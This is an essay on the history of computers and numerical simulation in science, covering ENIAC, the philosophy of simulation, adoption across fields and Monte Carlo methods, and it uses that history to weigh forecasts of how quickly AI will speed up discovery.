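# Electronic computers and simulation in science as a precedent for AI

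## How scientists calculated before computers, and what a simulation is

Electronic computers entered scientific work in the second half of the 1940s. Physicists, chemists, meteorologists and engineers used them to solve equations that they could write down but not work out by hand. Over the following decades numerical simulation, which means following a system step by step with arithmetic, became an ordinary part of research in all these fields. People who want to estimate how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change scientific discovery now look to the computer as a precedent, and they draw opposite lessons from it. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, a study of early computers at American universities, Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that gains come within years wherever a field has lacked tools rather than ideas, and they extend the lesson to AI. They contrast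 this with the usual economic account of general-purpose technologies (those that many sectors use, such as electricity), in which the benefits often take decades to arrive because they depend on other changes. Which lesson is right depends in part on how badly scientists needed more calculating capacity before 1945.

### Calculation before 1945

Until the 1940s a computer was usually a person. Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes how human computers calculated for governments, financial institutions, navigators, engineers and scientists, using mathematical tables, slide rules and calculating machines. Printed tables let users look up values such as logarithms instead of working them out each time, but people had to calculate the tables first. The largest such effort in the world was the Mathematical Tables Project in New York, which began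 as a New Deal work-relief scheme and ran from 1938 to 1946. According to *Prehistory*, an account by the US standards agency NIST, the project employed about 450 people at its peak and produced 37 volumes.

Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics but had not found a professional job, led the committee that broke each function down into worksheets. Most of the staff only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all the division. The staff did not understand negative numbers, so they used black and red pencils to keep track of signs. They added black to black and red to red, and handed any sheet with both colors to another group.

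Errors were a constant problem. Aldighieri and Malpassi mention that the 1836 Nautical Almanac carried errata to the errata of its errata. Computing teams therefore worked under a supervisor called the comparator, who searched the sheets for discrepancies, according to a Christian Science Monitor review of a history of the profession.

Desk machines helped modestly. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus traces the speed of calculation back to pencil and paper. He cites a 1909 report by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, in which a clerk with a Burroughs calculator added columns about six times as fast as a clerk without one. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan in four contests out of five. Punched cards made it easier to feed in large amounts of data.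 In a government test in 1889, Herman Hollerith's tabulator processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, but it could only count. Nordhaus estimates that the best machines before the Second World War were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil.

In *The Differential Analyzer* (1931), Vannevar Bush, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented a machine that calculated with rotating parts instead of digits. Its main parts were integrators, in which a small wheel rests on a spinning disc. The farther the wheel sits from the centre, the faster it turns, so its total rotation adds up a changing quantity over time. Operators connected six integrators through long shafts so that their rotations obeyed the equation they wanted to solve. The Computer History Museum notes that the answers were approximate and that every new problem needed a laborious set-up. Still,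 laboratories in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany, Norway and Russia built their own analysers, according to Owens (1986) in *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer*. Douglas Hartree, a physicist at Manchester, saw Bush's machine and returned with a plan for a working model in Meccano, the construction toy, according to Brooks, Keshavarzian and colleagues.

The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory used both people and differential analysers to prepare firing tables, from which gunners worked out how to aim. De Mol (2019) reports in *‘A pretence of what is not’?* that a person with a desk calculator needed about two eight-hour days to compute one trajectory. A differential analyser needed 15 to 30 minutes, plus a day on average to change over to a different type of trajectory. But its errors were 1 percent or more, and the work required results about ten times more accurate,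 so human computers had to smooth the machine's output by hand. The backlog kept growing. At one point the laboratory had more than 100 women students computing, and the War Department (1946) estimated that about 200 trained staff were needed to complete the tables.

### Laws without solutions

Solving an equation exactly means finding a formula that directly gives the answer for any moment. Many equations in physics have no known formula of this kind. One exists for the paths of two bodies that attract each other by gravity, but in general there is no practical formula for three. The equations for moving air are even harder to solve because the wind carries its own momentum, so the unknown speed appears in the equation multiplied by itself.

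Chemistry was the most extreme case. By the late 1920s, quantum mechanics had given physicists the equation that governs electrons in atoms and molecules. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of the theory, said in 1929 that physicists now knew the underlying laws completely. The only difficulty, he said, was that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble" (quoted by Preuss in a Berkeley Lab research review). The equation can be solved exactly for hydrogen, which has one electron. In atoms and molecules with more than one electron, the electrons repel each other, so nobody can solve for one without already knowing how the others behave.

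Scientists did attack such problems by hand. The War Department cited Hartree, who had spent 15 years on calculations of the structure of the atom. Aldighieri and Malpassi argue that researchers often knew which problems mattered and how to tackle them in principle, and lacked only feasible computation. They use the term "latent demand" for this stock of problems that scientists had already understood and formulated but could not yet feasibly compute. Dirac's remark only partly supports their argument, because he went on to call for practical approximate methods, and inventing good ones takes more than fast arithmetic.

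### A cooling cup, one minute at a time

When no formula exists, a scientist can still calculate, in small steps, how a system changes. A cooling cup of coffee is a convenient example because its equation also has an exact solution, which provides a check on the steps.

Suppose the coffee starts at 90°C in a room at 20°C. Its temperature falls at a rate, per minute, of 10 percent of the difference between its temperature and the room's. This rate decreases continuously as the coffee cools. A simulation with one-minute steps holds the rate fixed during each step, calculates how far the temperature drops, and starts the next step from the new temperature.

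*new temperature = old temperature − 0.1 × (old temperature − 20) × length of step in minutes*

| Minute | Temperature at start (°C) | Excess over room | Drop | Temperature at end (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.00 | 70.00 | 7.00 | 83.00 |
| 2 | 83.00 | 63.00 | 6.30 | 76.70 |
| 3 | 76.70 | 56.70 | 5.67 | 71.03 |

The exact formula, 20 + 70e^(−0.1t) with *t* in minutes, gives 71.86°C after three minutes. The simulated cup is 0.83 degrees too cold because the rule cools it for each whole minute at the rate that was right at the start of that minute. With half-minute steps, the same rule gives 71.46°C after six steps, an error of 0.40 degrees. Halving the step roughly halved the error and doubled the number of steps.

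Greater accuracy takes much more labour with this rule, which needs about 2,300 steps to bring the error down to a thousandth of a degree. Nordhaus roughly estimates that adding two five-digit numbers by hand takes seven seconds and multiplying them takes 80. At one multiplication and one subtraction per step, a human computer would need about 56 hours to calculate how the coffee cools over three minutes. Human computers also used better rules, which reach the same accuracy in far fewer steps, but the problems scientists cared about were far larger than this one.

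Most of those problems involve quantities that vary through space. To simulate the air over a continent, a meteorologist lays a grid of points across it, replaces the smooth rates of change in the equations with differences between values at neighbouring points, and updates every point at each time step. Replacing continuous space and time with a grid and short steps is called discretisation. A cubic grid with 100 points along each side has a million points. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by eight, and the time steps usually must be halved too, so the work grows sixteenfold.

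The word "simulation" also has a wider meaning. NASA's engineering standard for models (2024) defines it as imitating the behaviour of a system, which would include a flight trainer. De Mol finds that the term was not standard among the people who worked on the first electronic machines.

### ENIAC and the growth in speed

The Army's backlog of firing tables led to the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, or ENIAC, which John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert designed at the University of Pennsylvania. Construction began there in 1943, and the Army announced the finished machine in February 1946, too late for the war. It filled a room 30 feet by 50, weighed 30 tons, contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes and drew 150 kilowatts, according to the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946). It could perform 5,000 additions or 360 multiplications a second.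 At those rates, the 2,300 steps of the coffee cup calculation would have taken about seven seconds.

The War Department said ENIAC was 1,000 times as fast as the most advanced general-purpose calculating machine before it, and historians often repeat the figure. *Reckoners, ENIAC*, a chapter on the machine, gives a ratio of about 500 over its electromechanical rivals. In practice, users saw a smaller speedup than either figure. ENIAC's first problem would have taken a trained human computer 100 years, and its users finished it in two weeks. The machine calculated for two hours of that time, and people spent the rest going over the results and the details of operation.

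Preparing a problem was slow too. The scientist had to write down the equations and break them into a sequence of additions, multiplications and transfers between units. In ENIAC's original form, operators entered that sequence by plugging in cables and setting switches, which came close to building a new special-purpose machine each time. After the Army moved ENIAC to its laboratory in Maryland, engineers rewired it permanently so that users could write their instructions in code. De Mol points out that slower machines, such as Howard Aiken's Mark I at Harvard, already worked with digits and could choose the next operation based on an earlier result. ENIAC added electronic speed, which made it necessary to program in advance, since no operator could call for 5,000 additions a second by hand. Its users ran over a hundred problems, including the first weather forecasts made by computer, in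 1950.

Nordhaus dates the break in the long-run trend to about 1944. His index sets hand calculation at one and takes the median machine of each period:

| Period | Median computing power (hand calculation = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1900–1939 | 18 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,700 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million |

Drawing on Nordhaus's work, Aldighieri and Malpassi report that computations per second rose roughly 100,000-fold between 1945 and 1970. The medians rose less, by about 1,700-fold from the 1940s to the 1960s and 45,000-fold from the 1940s to the 1970s. The 100,000-fold figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it depends on which machines one compares.

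The growth has continued. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, leads the November 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026). It sustains 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion arithmetic operations a second, which is some 440 trillion times ENIAC's rate of addition. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the machine draws 42.2 megawatts, about 280 times as much power as ENIAC.

### Verification and validation

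A fast calculation can still give a wrong answer. If a programmer calculates the coffee's temperature in steps of 25 minutes, the result is −85°C after one step and 177.5°C after two. The equation is the same as before and the arithmetic is correct, but the steps are too long for the method to work.

Verification checks for faults of this kind. The National Academies define it as determining how accurately a program solves the equations of the mathematical model, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Roache (1998), borrowing from earlier writers, summarizes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". For the cup, verification means comparing the computed temperatures with the exact formula, while validation means comparing them with thermometer readings from a real cup. An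 open cup also loses heat by evaporation, which may not follow the simple proportional rule, and shortening the step will not remove an error that comes from the rule itself.

Neither check gives a simple yes or no. A program can pass many tests and still contain an error, and most problems worth simulating have no exact formula to compare with. A model may also predict one quantity well and another badly. People often most want a simulation for new conditions. The National Academies warn particularly about these, because physical effects may appear that the model handles poorly and that earlier comparisons with experiment did not reveal.

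### Three dates

How fast computers changed a science depends on whether one dates the first demonstration or the start of dependable use. The first demonstration is when a computer first carried out a scientific task, however badly. Dependable use starts later, when practitioners can rely on the computed result in their ordinary work. In ballistics, the differential analyser had reached only the first stage. It traced a trajectory in half an hour or less, but people still had to correct the result by hand before it was fit for a firing table.

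The remaining date is when research output measurably rose. Economists look for this rise by counting papers, citations or patents before and after scientists gained access to computers, which American research universities acquired one after another up to 1969. These counts are only a proxy for discoveries. They also need not rise at the same time as computers come into dependable use. Meteorologists can publish many papers on forecasts that are not yet reliable, and an engineering firm can rely on a simulation every day without publishing anything.

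## New method or faster arithmetic: the main views of what computers did to science

Scientists, historians and philosophers disagree about what the speed of computers did to science. Some argue that computation became a third way of finding things out, equal to theory and experiment. Others argue that computers mostly did what people had already been doing by hand, but far faster. Economists have a related dispute about how long such a technology takes to produce benefits.

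### The third pillar

In the 1980s the American physicist Kenneth Wilson began campaigning for recognition of computational science. He had won the 1982 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on phase changes, such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron, in which he used computers to evaluate the equations. According to American Scientist's *Computational Thinking in Science* (2017), he argued that every discipline had very hard problems, or "grand challenges", that would yield to massive computation. He and his allies presented computation as a new paradigm that complemented theory and experiment. They also lobbied for funding, and their efforts culminated in the High-Performance Computing Act, which the US Congress passed in 1991.

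The philosophical claim that computation was a third way of doing science, alongside theory and experiment, and the request for funds supported each other. A supercomputer cost about $30 million in 1990. If computation was only a tool, its users had to justify each machine by the theory or experiment it served, but if it was a third way of doing science, they could plausibly ask for a separate budget.

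Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist who directed one of the five supercomputer centres supported by the National Science Foundation, made the scientific case at a symposium recorded in the National Academy of Sciences' *Science at the Frontier* (1992). Since Newton, physicists had written their laws using calculus. Mathematicians can find all the solutions when the equations are linear (so that any two solutions add up to another) and separate into simpler ones. But non-linear equations govern much of nature, and progress on those had been slower. Physicists had used approximations that were good enough for a particular experiment and left most of the possible solutions unexplored. With a computer they could work out realistic solutions and then change one variable at a time, "as if one were performing actual experiments on physical reality". Smarr quoted the mathematician James Glimm, who expected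 computers to affect science at least as profoundly as calculus had because, like calculus, they greatly widened the range of problems that people could solve.

The historian I. Bernard Cohen thought the computer had changed how scientists think and formulate theories, and his example was computer models of the world's weather. He contrasted the computer with the telescope, because he credited the revolution in seventeenth-century astronomy to Galileo's intellect and not to his instrument. Cohen made this argument in *Revolution in Science* (1985), which Hashagen quotes in *The Computation of Nature* (2013).

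Hashagen traces part of this change to John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first computers that stored their own programs. Von Neumann had to solve equations for moving fluids during the wartime atomic bomb project, and traditional methods did not work. In 1946 he proposed that large computing machines, which did not yet exist, should solve such equations numerically. He later took the more radical view that a mathematical construct was enough if, with some verbal interpretation, it described what people observed. Physicists had usually begun with a physical picture of a process and then expressed it in mathematics. But Hashagen points out that a numerical answer gives less insight into a process than a formula does, and that when it differs from an experiment, scientists find it harder to explain why.

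Oden and Ghattas (2014) make the boldest version of the claim in *Computational Science*, calling the field "the single most important scientific advance in human history". They argue that it lets scientists reconstruct the past causes of what they now observe, run through thousands of scenarios, improve designs, and study events that no experiment can reach. Both worked at the University of Texas institute that the article promotes. Some items on their list are also differences of scale, since engineers compared designs on paper long before 1945. Their best example is the study of things nobody can experiment on, such as exploding stars. Weinzierl (2021) uses the idea of a third pillar more modestly in *The Pillars of Science*, a chapter of a textbook on scientific computing. He concedes that others can challenge the idea but keeps it because it helps to mark out a field of research.

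### Is simulation philosophically new?

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argues that simulation changed what it means to know something in science. Philosophers have nearly always treated knowledge as something that humans acquire and check, but in his view, machines in a growing number of fields now do part of this work better than people can. Scientists therefore have to judge methods that exceed their own abilities.

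Humphreys's central concept is epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know every element that bears on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person, given human limits, could never know them all. Nobody can check every step of a calculation that updates a million grid points thousands of times, the way anyone can check the three lines of the coffee-cup table. Humphreys accepts that large teams had already produced results that no single member fully understood, but he thinks simulation differs because no group, however large, could in practice reproduce the calculation.

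Humphreys also stresses the difference between what scientists can do in practice and what they could do in principle. A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting.

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation* (2009), reject most of this. They agree that simulation is a permanent and important addition to the methods of science, but deny that it raises more than a few new philosophical problems. To support this, they find each supposed novelty in older science.

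Some writers had argued that people who run simulations experiment on an artificial world instead of the real one. Frigg and Reiss reply that medical researchers do the same when they use mice to test whether smoking causes cancer, as do engineers when they put a model wing in a wind tunnel. The philosopher Eric Winsberg had argued that simulations need a new theory of justification, because their builders start from an accepted theory, add approximations that the theory does not dictate, and often have little data to compare their results with. Frigg and Reiss reply that ordinary modelling works the same way. For example, physicists who treated the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid took similar shortcuts using only pencil and paper.

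Frigg and Reiss argue that simulations relate to the world in the same way as other models. Their example is a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. When the hinge is locked, the equation of motion has an exact solution. When the hinge is free, the equation has none, and a computer must calculate the motion in steps. The symbols for angle, position and momentum mean the same thing in both cases. If a mathematician found an exact solution for the free hinge, they argue, nobody would need to rethink how the equation describes the pendulum.

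They are equally sceptical that simulation lies "in between" theory and experiment. Taken literally, this means that simulation is, say, more reliable than theory but less reliable than experiment, which isn't true in general. A good simulation can be a better guide to how air flows in the open than a wind tunnel, because the tunnel's walls create turbulence that open air does not have. If the phrase means only that simulation has features of both theory and experiment, it also applies to thought experiments.

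Humphreys replies that an exact solution for the hinged pendulum would change something important, because scientists could then follow the whole route from equation to prediction. Frigg and Reiss had imagined a computer that instantly calculates every state of a system, which he calls a fantasy. He also concedes some points, saying that he never believed in the artificial worlds and that he reads "in between" as a metaphor.

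The dispute continues. The February 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) reports Winsberg's answer that the novelty lies in the combination of features rather than in any one of them. It also describes newer proposals that treat a simulation as a scientific instrument, which engineers must refine and calibrate before anyone can rely on it.

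Frigg and Reiss concede a point to Winsberg that is the most useful one for judging how quickly computers changed science. If a model with an exact solution disagrees with the data and the algebra is correct, the model's assumptions must be wrong, but if a simulation disagrees, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the method of calculation, or both. Even when a simulation agrees with the data, two errors may have cancelled out. The opacity that Humphreys describes leads to the same difficulty, because nobody can settle the matter by reading through the calculation. Whichever side is right about the philosophy, scientists have to build trust in a simulation by testing it, and a faster machine shortens only part of that work.

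### Routines that came before the machine

Historians who stress continuity look at what scientists were doing just before they got a computer. Jon Agar, a British historian, compared several fields in *What Difference Did Computers Make?* (2006). In Hashagen's summary, Agar argues that a discipline computerised in the 1950s only if it already had "material practices of computation", meaning people, tables, machines and routines for doing sums. Agar also observes, in a passage quoted in Parolini's workshop draft *The Computerization of the Rothamsted Statistics Department* (2012), that scientists usually first proposed a computer when their existing methods could still do the job but they could plausibly argue that those methods were near their limits.

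X-ray crystallography fits this well. A crystallographer directs X-rays at a crystal, in which the same arrangement of atoms repeats over and over. The crystal scatters the rays into a pattern of spots, sometimes thousands of them. Each spot corresponds to a wave in the density of electrons inside the crystal, and its brightness reveals the height of that wave. Adding up all the waves gives the density at any point, and the peaks show where the atoms are. Along a single line through the crystal, the sum is

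*density at x = average density + sum over all waves of A × cos(2πhx − φ)*

where *x* is the position as a fraction of the repeating unit, *h* is the number of times the wave repeats within that unit, *A* is its height and *φ*, the phase, says how far it is shifted along the line. The crystallographer has to repeat the sum for every point of the map. A map of 10,000 points based on 1,000 waves needs ten million terms.

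The sums were tedious but all alike, and crystallographers had spent years making them easier. From the 1930s they used card strips printed with the values of the waves, so they only had to pick out the right strips and add. Watkin's *Small Molecule Computing* shows the mechanical, electrical and optical devices that people built for the same purpose, and the punched-card accounting machines that followed. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* (2010) reports that many crystallographers were moving to punched cards by the late 1940s. When Cambridge University completed its electronic computer, EDSAC, in 1949, crystallographers already had a problem in a form it could handle.

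John Kendrew, a Cambridge crystallographer, was an early user of the EDSAC computer. He wanted to determine the structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, and received the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so. He and John Bennett presented their method for doing the calculations on EDSAC at a conference in Manchester in 1951 and published a longer account in 1952, according to History of Information. *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, however, dates the first use of computers in protein crystallography to 1958. That was the year the calculations helped to produce the first myoglobin structure, seven years after Kendrew and Bennett showed that a computer could do them.

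Slow arithmetic does not fully explain that delay, so Kendrew's problem was only partly one of latent demand for calculation. The spots record the height of each wave but not its phase, and crystallographers cannot begin the sum without the phases. In 1951 they had no working way to find the phases for proteins. They found one a few years later by comparing crystals with and without added heavy atoms, which required laboratory chemistry.

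Dorothy Hodgkin at Oxford had more success early on, with a smaller molecule. Hashagen cites her structure of vitamin B12, which helped win her a Nobel Prize, as a clear case of a discovery that depended on one of the first electronic computers. Hodgkin also chaired the committee that advised Oxford on its first computer, a Ferranti Mercury that arrived in 1959 (IMA, *Women's Stories from the Computer Room*). For *Scientific Computing in the Cavendish Laboratory and the pioneering women Computors*, Allan and Leedham (2021) went through hundreds of papers on crystallography and radio astronomy from Cambridge's physics laboratory and found that the use of computers rose considerably between 1949 and 1975.

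By contrast, natural history, which Agar also examined, had few long calculations for a machine to take over. Naturalists collected specimens, named them and compared them with others. A field's use for computers depended more on whether it had routine calculations than on its subject, and other parts of biology did have them. Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London, had employed human computers in its statistics department since the 1920s. It added punched-card machines in the 1940s and an electronic computer, an Elliott 401, in 1954. A similar pattern later appeared at American universities, where Aldighieri and Malpassi found that fields that had relied on manual calculation took up computers earlier and used them more.

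Rothamsted also shows that Agar's thesis needs qualifying. Rothamsted got its computer because of an existing routine, but Frank Yates, who ran the department, meant to do something new with it. He wanted it more to analyse many variables at once than to save labour. Such analysis was almost impossible with the machines he had. The physicist Patrick Blackett and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who reviewed the request, backed it on similar grounds.

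Knowing both reviewers from wartime research helped him. Computers were scarce, and access to them depended partly on a scientist's contacts. How early a field adopted computers is therefore an imperfect measure of how much calculation it needed.

### What changed was the time science took

Hashagen reviews this history as a whole and finds no single computer revolution. Some fields used computers to solve equations, some to control experiments, and some to store and search information, and the effects varied by field. He concludes that in almost all of them the computer fundamentally changed "the time-economy of science". He also doubts that simulation began with electronic machines. From the eighteenth century, astronomers approximated the motion of three bodies numerically and gave the work to teams of human computers.

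This view is closer to the third-pillar view than it sounds. Hashagen himself describes the equations of fluid flow as hopeless for teams of human computers. When a calculation that would have taken centuries takes a week, scientists ask questions they would not have bothered to ask before. Humphreys's million-year weather model illustrates the same point, since its only defect is that it is slow. The historian Ensmenger (2012) objects to treating the computer as merely the most convenient current tool for timeless scientific tasks, because this overlooks how much daily laboratory work changed.

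Saving time can amount to a new method, but only in some fields. In crystallography, computers sped up the solving of small molecules, which people could already do by hand, and made it feasible to solve proteins. Faster arithmetic changed little in much of natural history in the 1950s.

### Decades or years

The best-known argument for a slow payoff comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he tried to explain why computers had spread through American business without any visible rise in productivity by comparing them with the electric dynamo. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The share took roughly two more decades to reach half, and the surge in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

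David attributed the delay to the layout of factories. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Many owners who bought electric motors at first used them to turn the same shafts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. That usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still made money. David expected the gains from computers to come late for similar reasons, once firms had reorganised their work around them.

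Electronic computers were slow to change research practice. When the Elliott 401 reached Rothamsted, Yates could use only a third of its memory, and it came with almost no programs. His staff spent years writing a library of statistical routines and had to redo much of it when they replaced the machine in the 1960s. Yates called electronic computers the second revolution in statistics, after desk calculators, but his department went on using desk calculators and punched cards until he retired in 1968. Hashagen judges that scientists could count on computers and software for quick, reliable results on most of their problems only in the late twentieth century.

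Aldighieri and Malpassi make the opposing case for fields where calculation was the bottleneck. A physicist who has already written down an equation needs a machine, a program and some machine time to solve it, but not a new building or a new division of labour across a whole industry. Kendrew and Bennett presented their first results only two years after Cambridge completed EDSAC.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because David was concerned with productivity across a whole economy, while Aldighieri and Malpassi count papers and citations in particular fields. Crystallography gives some support to both. Crystallographers using computers had a working calculation within two years and a protein structure after nine, and routine use across the laboratory came later still.

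### Where the views part

The third-pillar view is strongest if computers gave scientists methods that had no real counterpart in hand calculation. The leading candidate for such a method is calculation by random sampling, which physicists at Los Alamos developed after the war. The view would also gain support if someone had run a program and found something nobody was looking for.

The evidence on pace is how many years passed between the first computed weather forecasts or molecules and results that forecasters and chemists could depend on. Oden and Ghattas write about simulation replacing experiments, and the record in particle physics, nuclear testing and aircraft design shows how far it did. Wilson believed that massive computation would solve hard problems, which raises the question of how much better the answers became when computing power grew tenfold.

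David's argument and the bottleneck argument imply different effects on measured research output after universities got computers, and later networks and supercomputers. If reorganisation caused the delay, much of it should have come from writing and checking software. Forecasts from the early years show whether anyone could have judged the pace in advance.

Each view also implies something about AI. If computation was a third pillar of science, AI may become a way of doing research in its own right and lead to discoveries that theory, experiment and simulation could not reach. On the continuity view, AI will spread first where scientists have already made part of their work routine, and it will mainly save them time. If David's comparison holds, most of the gains will probably come only after laboratories and institutions have spent decades reorganising around the technology. If returns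 come quickly wherever a bottleneck is removed, AI will speed up some fields within years and do little for fields that lack something it cannot supply.

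## Monte Carlo methods: from Los Alamos to general scientific practice

The Monte Carlo method estimates a quantity by drawing random samples instead of solving an equation. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, developed it in 1946 and 1947.

Stanislaw Ulam, a Los Alamos mathematician, got the idea for the Monte Carlo method in 1946 while playing solitaire as he recovered from an illness. Eckhardt (1987) quotes his recollection that he tried to work out the odds of winning by pure combinatorics, then wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins.

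### Following neutrons one at a time

Ulam discussed the idea with John von Neumann, who saw that it could be used to study how neutrons spread through matter, a problem that scientists at the laboratory were working on. An equation for the whole population of neutrons has to cover every position, speed and direction at once, and nobody could solve it for realistic cases. But physicists knew fairly well how likely a single neutron was to bounce off a nucleus, be absorbed by it or split it.

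A Monte Carlo program for neutron shielding follows one imaginary neutron at a time. Suppose neutrons enter a wall in which they travel two centimetres on average between collisions, and in which 70 percent of collisions deflect the neutron and 30 percent absorb it. The program draws a random number *x* between 0 and 1 and sets the distance to the next collision at −2 ln *x* centimetres, which makes short flights common and long ones rare. If *x* is 0.5, the neutron travels 1.4 centimetres. The program then draws a second random number. If it is below 0.7, the neutron bounces off in a new random direction; otherwise it is absorbed. The program repeats these steps until the neutron is absorbed or leaves the wall. After 10,000 neutrons, the share that came out on the far side is an estimate of how much the wall leaks.

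In March 1947 von Neumann sent Robert Richtmyer, a physicist at Los Alamos, an 81-step plan of this kind. Eckhardt calls it the first formulation of a Monte Carlo computation for an electronic computer. Their colleague Nicholas Metropolis suggested the name, thinking of an uncle of Ulam's who borrowed money from relatives to go gambling.

*Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*, by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, reconstructs the first runs from archives. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, had no mathematical training beyond school, but she took over most of the diagramming and coding. She and Metropolis ran the program on ENIAC in April and May 1948. Each punched card held the state of one neutron. The machine read a card, simulated what happened next and punched new cards, which the operators sorted and fed back in. The run covered seven problems and produced more than 20,000 cards. A second run that autumn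 produced about 100,000.

The first run mainly tested the technique. The following February, the team found an error in one problem from the second run and had to repeat it. The head of the laboratory's theoretical division complained that ENIAC was still experimental for serious computation of this kind. But Los Alamos kept using ENIAC, and Haigh and colleagues write that Monte Carlo quickly became indispensable to nuclear science.

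The program also needed random numbers, and reading them from cards was slow, so von Neumann had the machine square each number and keep the middle digits as the next one. The square of 1234 is 01522756, so the next number is 5227, and the one after that is 3215. The first number completely determines the sequence, which eventually repeats. Von Neumann joked that anyone who produced random digits by arithmetic was "in a state of sin", but he needed only a few thousand numbers that looked random enough.

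### The price of another digit

Estimating π shows how accurate random sampling is. In a square with sides of length one, a quarter circle of radius one centred on a corner covers π/4 of the area, or about 78.5 percent. To estimate π, one scatters 10,000 random points over the square, counts those less than one unit from that corner, divides by 10,000 and multiplies by four. If 7,890 points fall inside the quarter circle, the estimate is 3.156.

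Another 10,000 points would give a slightly different answer. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

*standard error = 4 × √(p(1 − p)/n)*

where *p* is the share of the square inside the quarter circle and *n* is the number of points. For 10,000 points it comes to 0.016, so about two estimates in three fall between 3.125 and 3.158. Because *n* sits under a square root, cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many points. One more decimal digit requires a million points, and the next requires 100 million.

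This is an inefficient way to calculate π, especially by hand. Each point requires squaring two numbers. At Nordhaus's estimate of 80 seconds per multiplication, a human computer would need 11 working weeks to do the multiplications for 10,000 points and about 22 years for a million. ENIAC could do the multiplications for a million points in about an hour and a half.

Sampling is worthwhile when a problem has many dimensions. Galison's *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone* recounts an example that Metropolis and Ulam published in 1949. Measuring a volume in 20 dimensions with a grid of ten divisions along each axis would require checking 10²⁰ boxes. Metropolis and Ulam proposed sampling about 10,000 of them instead. The formula for the standard error does not include the number of dimensions.

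Rare events remain hard to estimate. If only ten neutrons in a thousand get through a wall, the leakage estimate has a standard error of about 30 percent. Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, promoted remedies such as steering extra neutrons toward the region of interest and correcting the result for the bias.

### The Metropolis algorithm

Simple random sampling fails for a dense liquid. To find the liquid's pressure, a physicist has to average over all arrangements of its molecules, giving each the weight exp(−*E*/*kT*), so that low-energy arrangements count most. Here *E* is the energy of the arrangement, *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant that converts temperature into energy. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, studied a two-dimensional model liquid of 224 hard discs, whose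 positions take 448 numbers to describe. If a program places the discs at random in a tight space, some will almost certainly overlap, which gives the arrangement a weight of zero.

Their solution was to let the program wander from one arrangement to the next so that it visits each as often as its weight requires:

1. Start with any arrangement, such as a regular lattice.
2. Propose moving one particle a short random distance.
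3. Calculate the change in energy, Δ*E*.
4. If the energy falls, accept the move. If it rises, accept the move with probability exp(−Δ*E*/*kT*), by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and accepting if it is smaller than this value.
5. Record the quantity of interest for the current arrangement. After a rejected move, count the old arrangement again.
6. Go on to the next particle, and average the records at the end.

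A system with only two arrangements shows why this works. Suppose exp(−Δ*E*/*kT*) is one quarter for the step up from the low-energy arrangement to the high one. The low arrangement should occur four times as often. Take 1,000 copies of the system, 800 low and 200 high, and propose a switch for every copy. All 200 high copies move down, and a quarter of the 800 low ones, also 200, move up, so the numbers stay the same. If the copies start at 500 each, 500 move down and 125 move up, which gives 875 low and 125 high. The next round gives about 781 and 219, and the numbers soon settle at 800 and 200.

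The example also explains step 5. A single copy that recorded only its accepted moves would alternate between low and high and count them equally often. The rejected moves give the low arrangement its extra weight.

With many arrangements, the same balance holds between every pair, provided that a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed. Physicists call this detailed balance. The program must also be able to reach every arrangement eventually. The proof does not show how long this takes, and Metropolis and colleagues warned that if the moves are too large, the program rejects most of them, and if they are too small, the arrangement hardly changes.

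"Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines" (1953) reported a simulation of hard discs run on the MANIAC, a new Los Alamos computer that Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou later used to study a vibrating chain. Moving every disc once took about three minutes, and each point on the pressure curve took four to five hours. The average error was about 3 percent, and the results agreed with existing theories at the high and low densities where those theories were expected to work.

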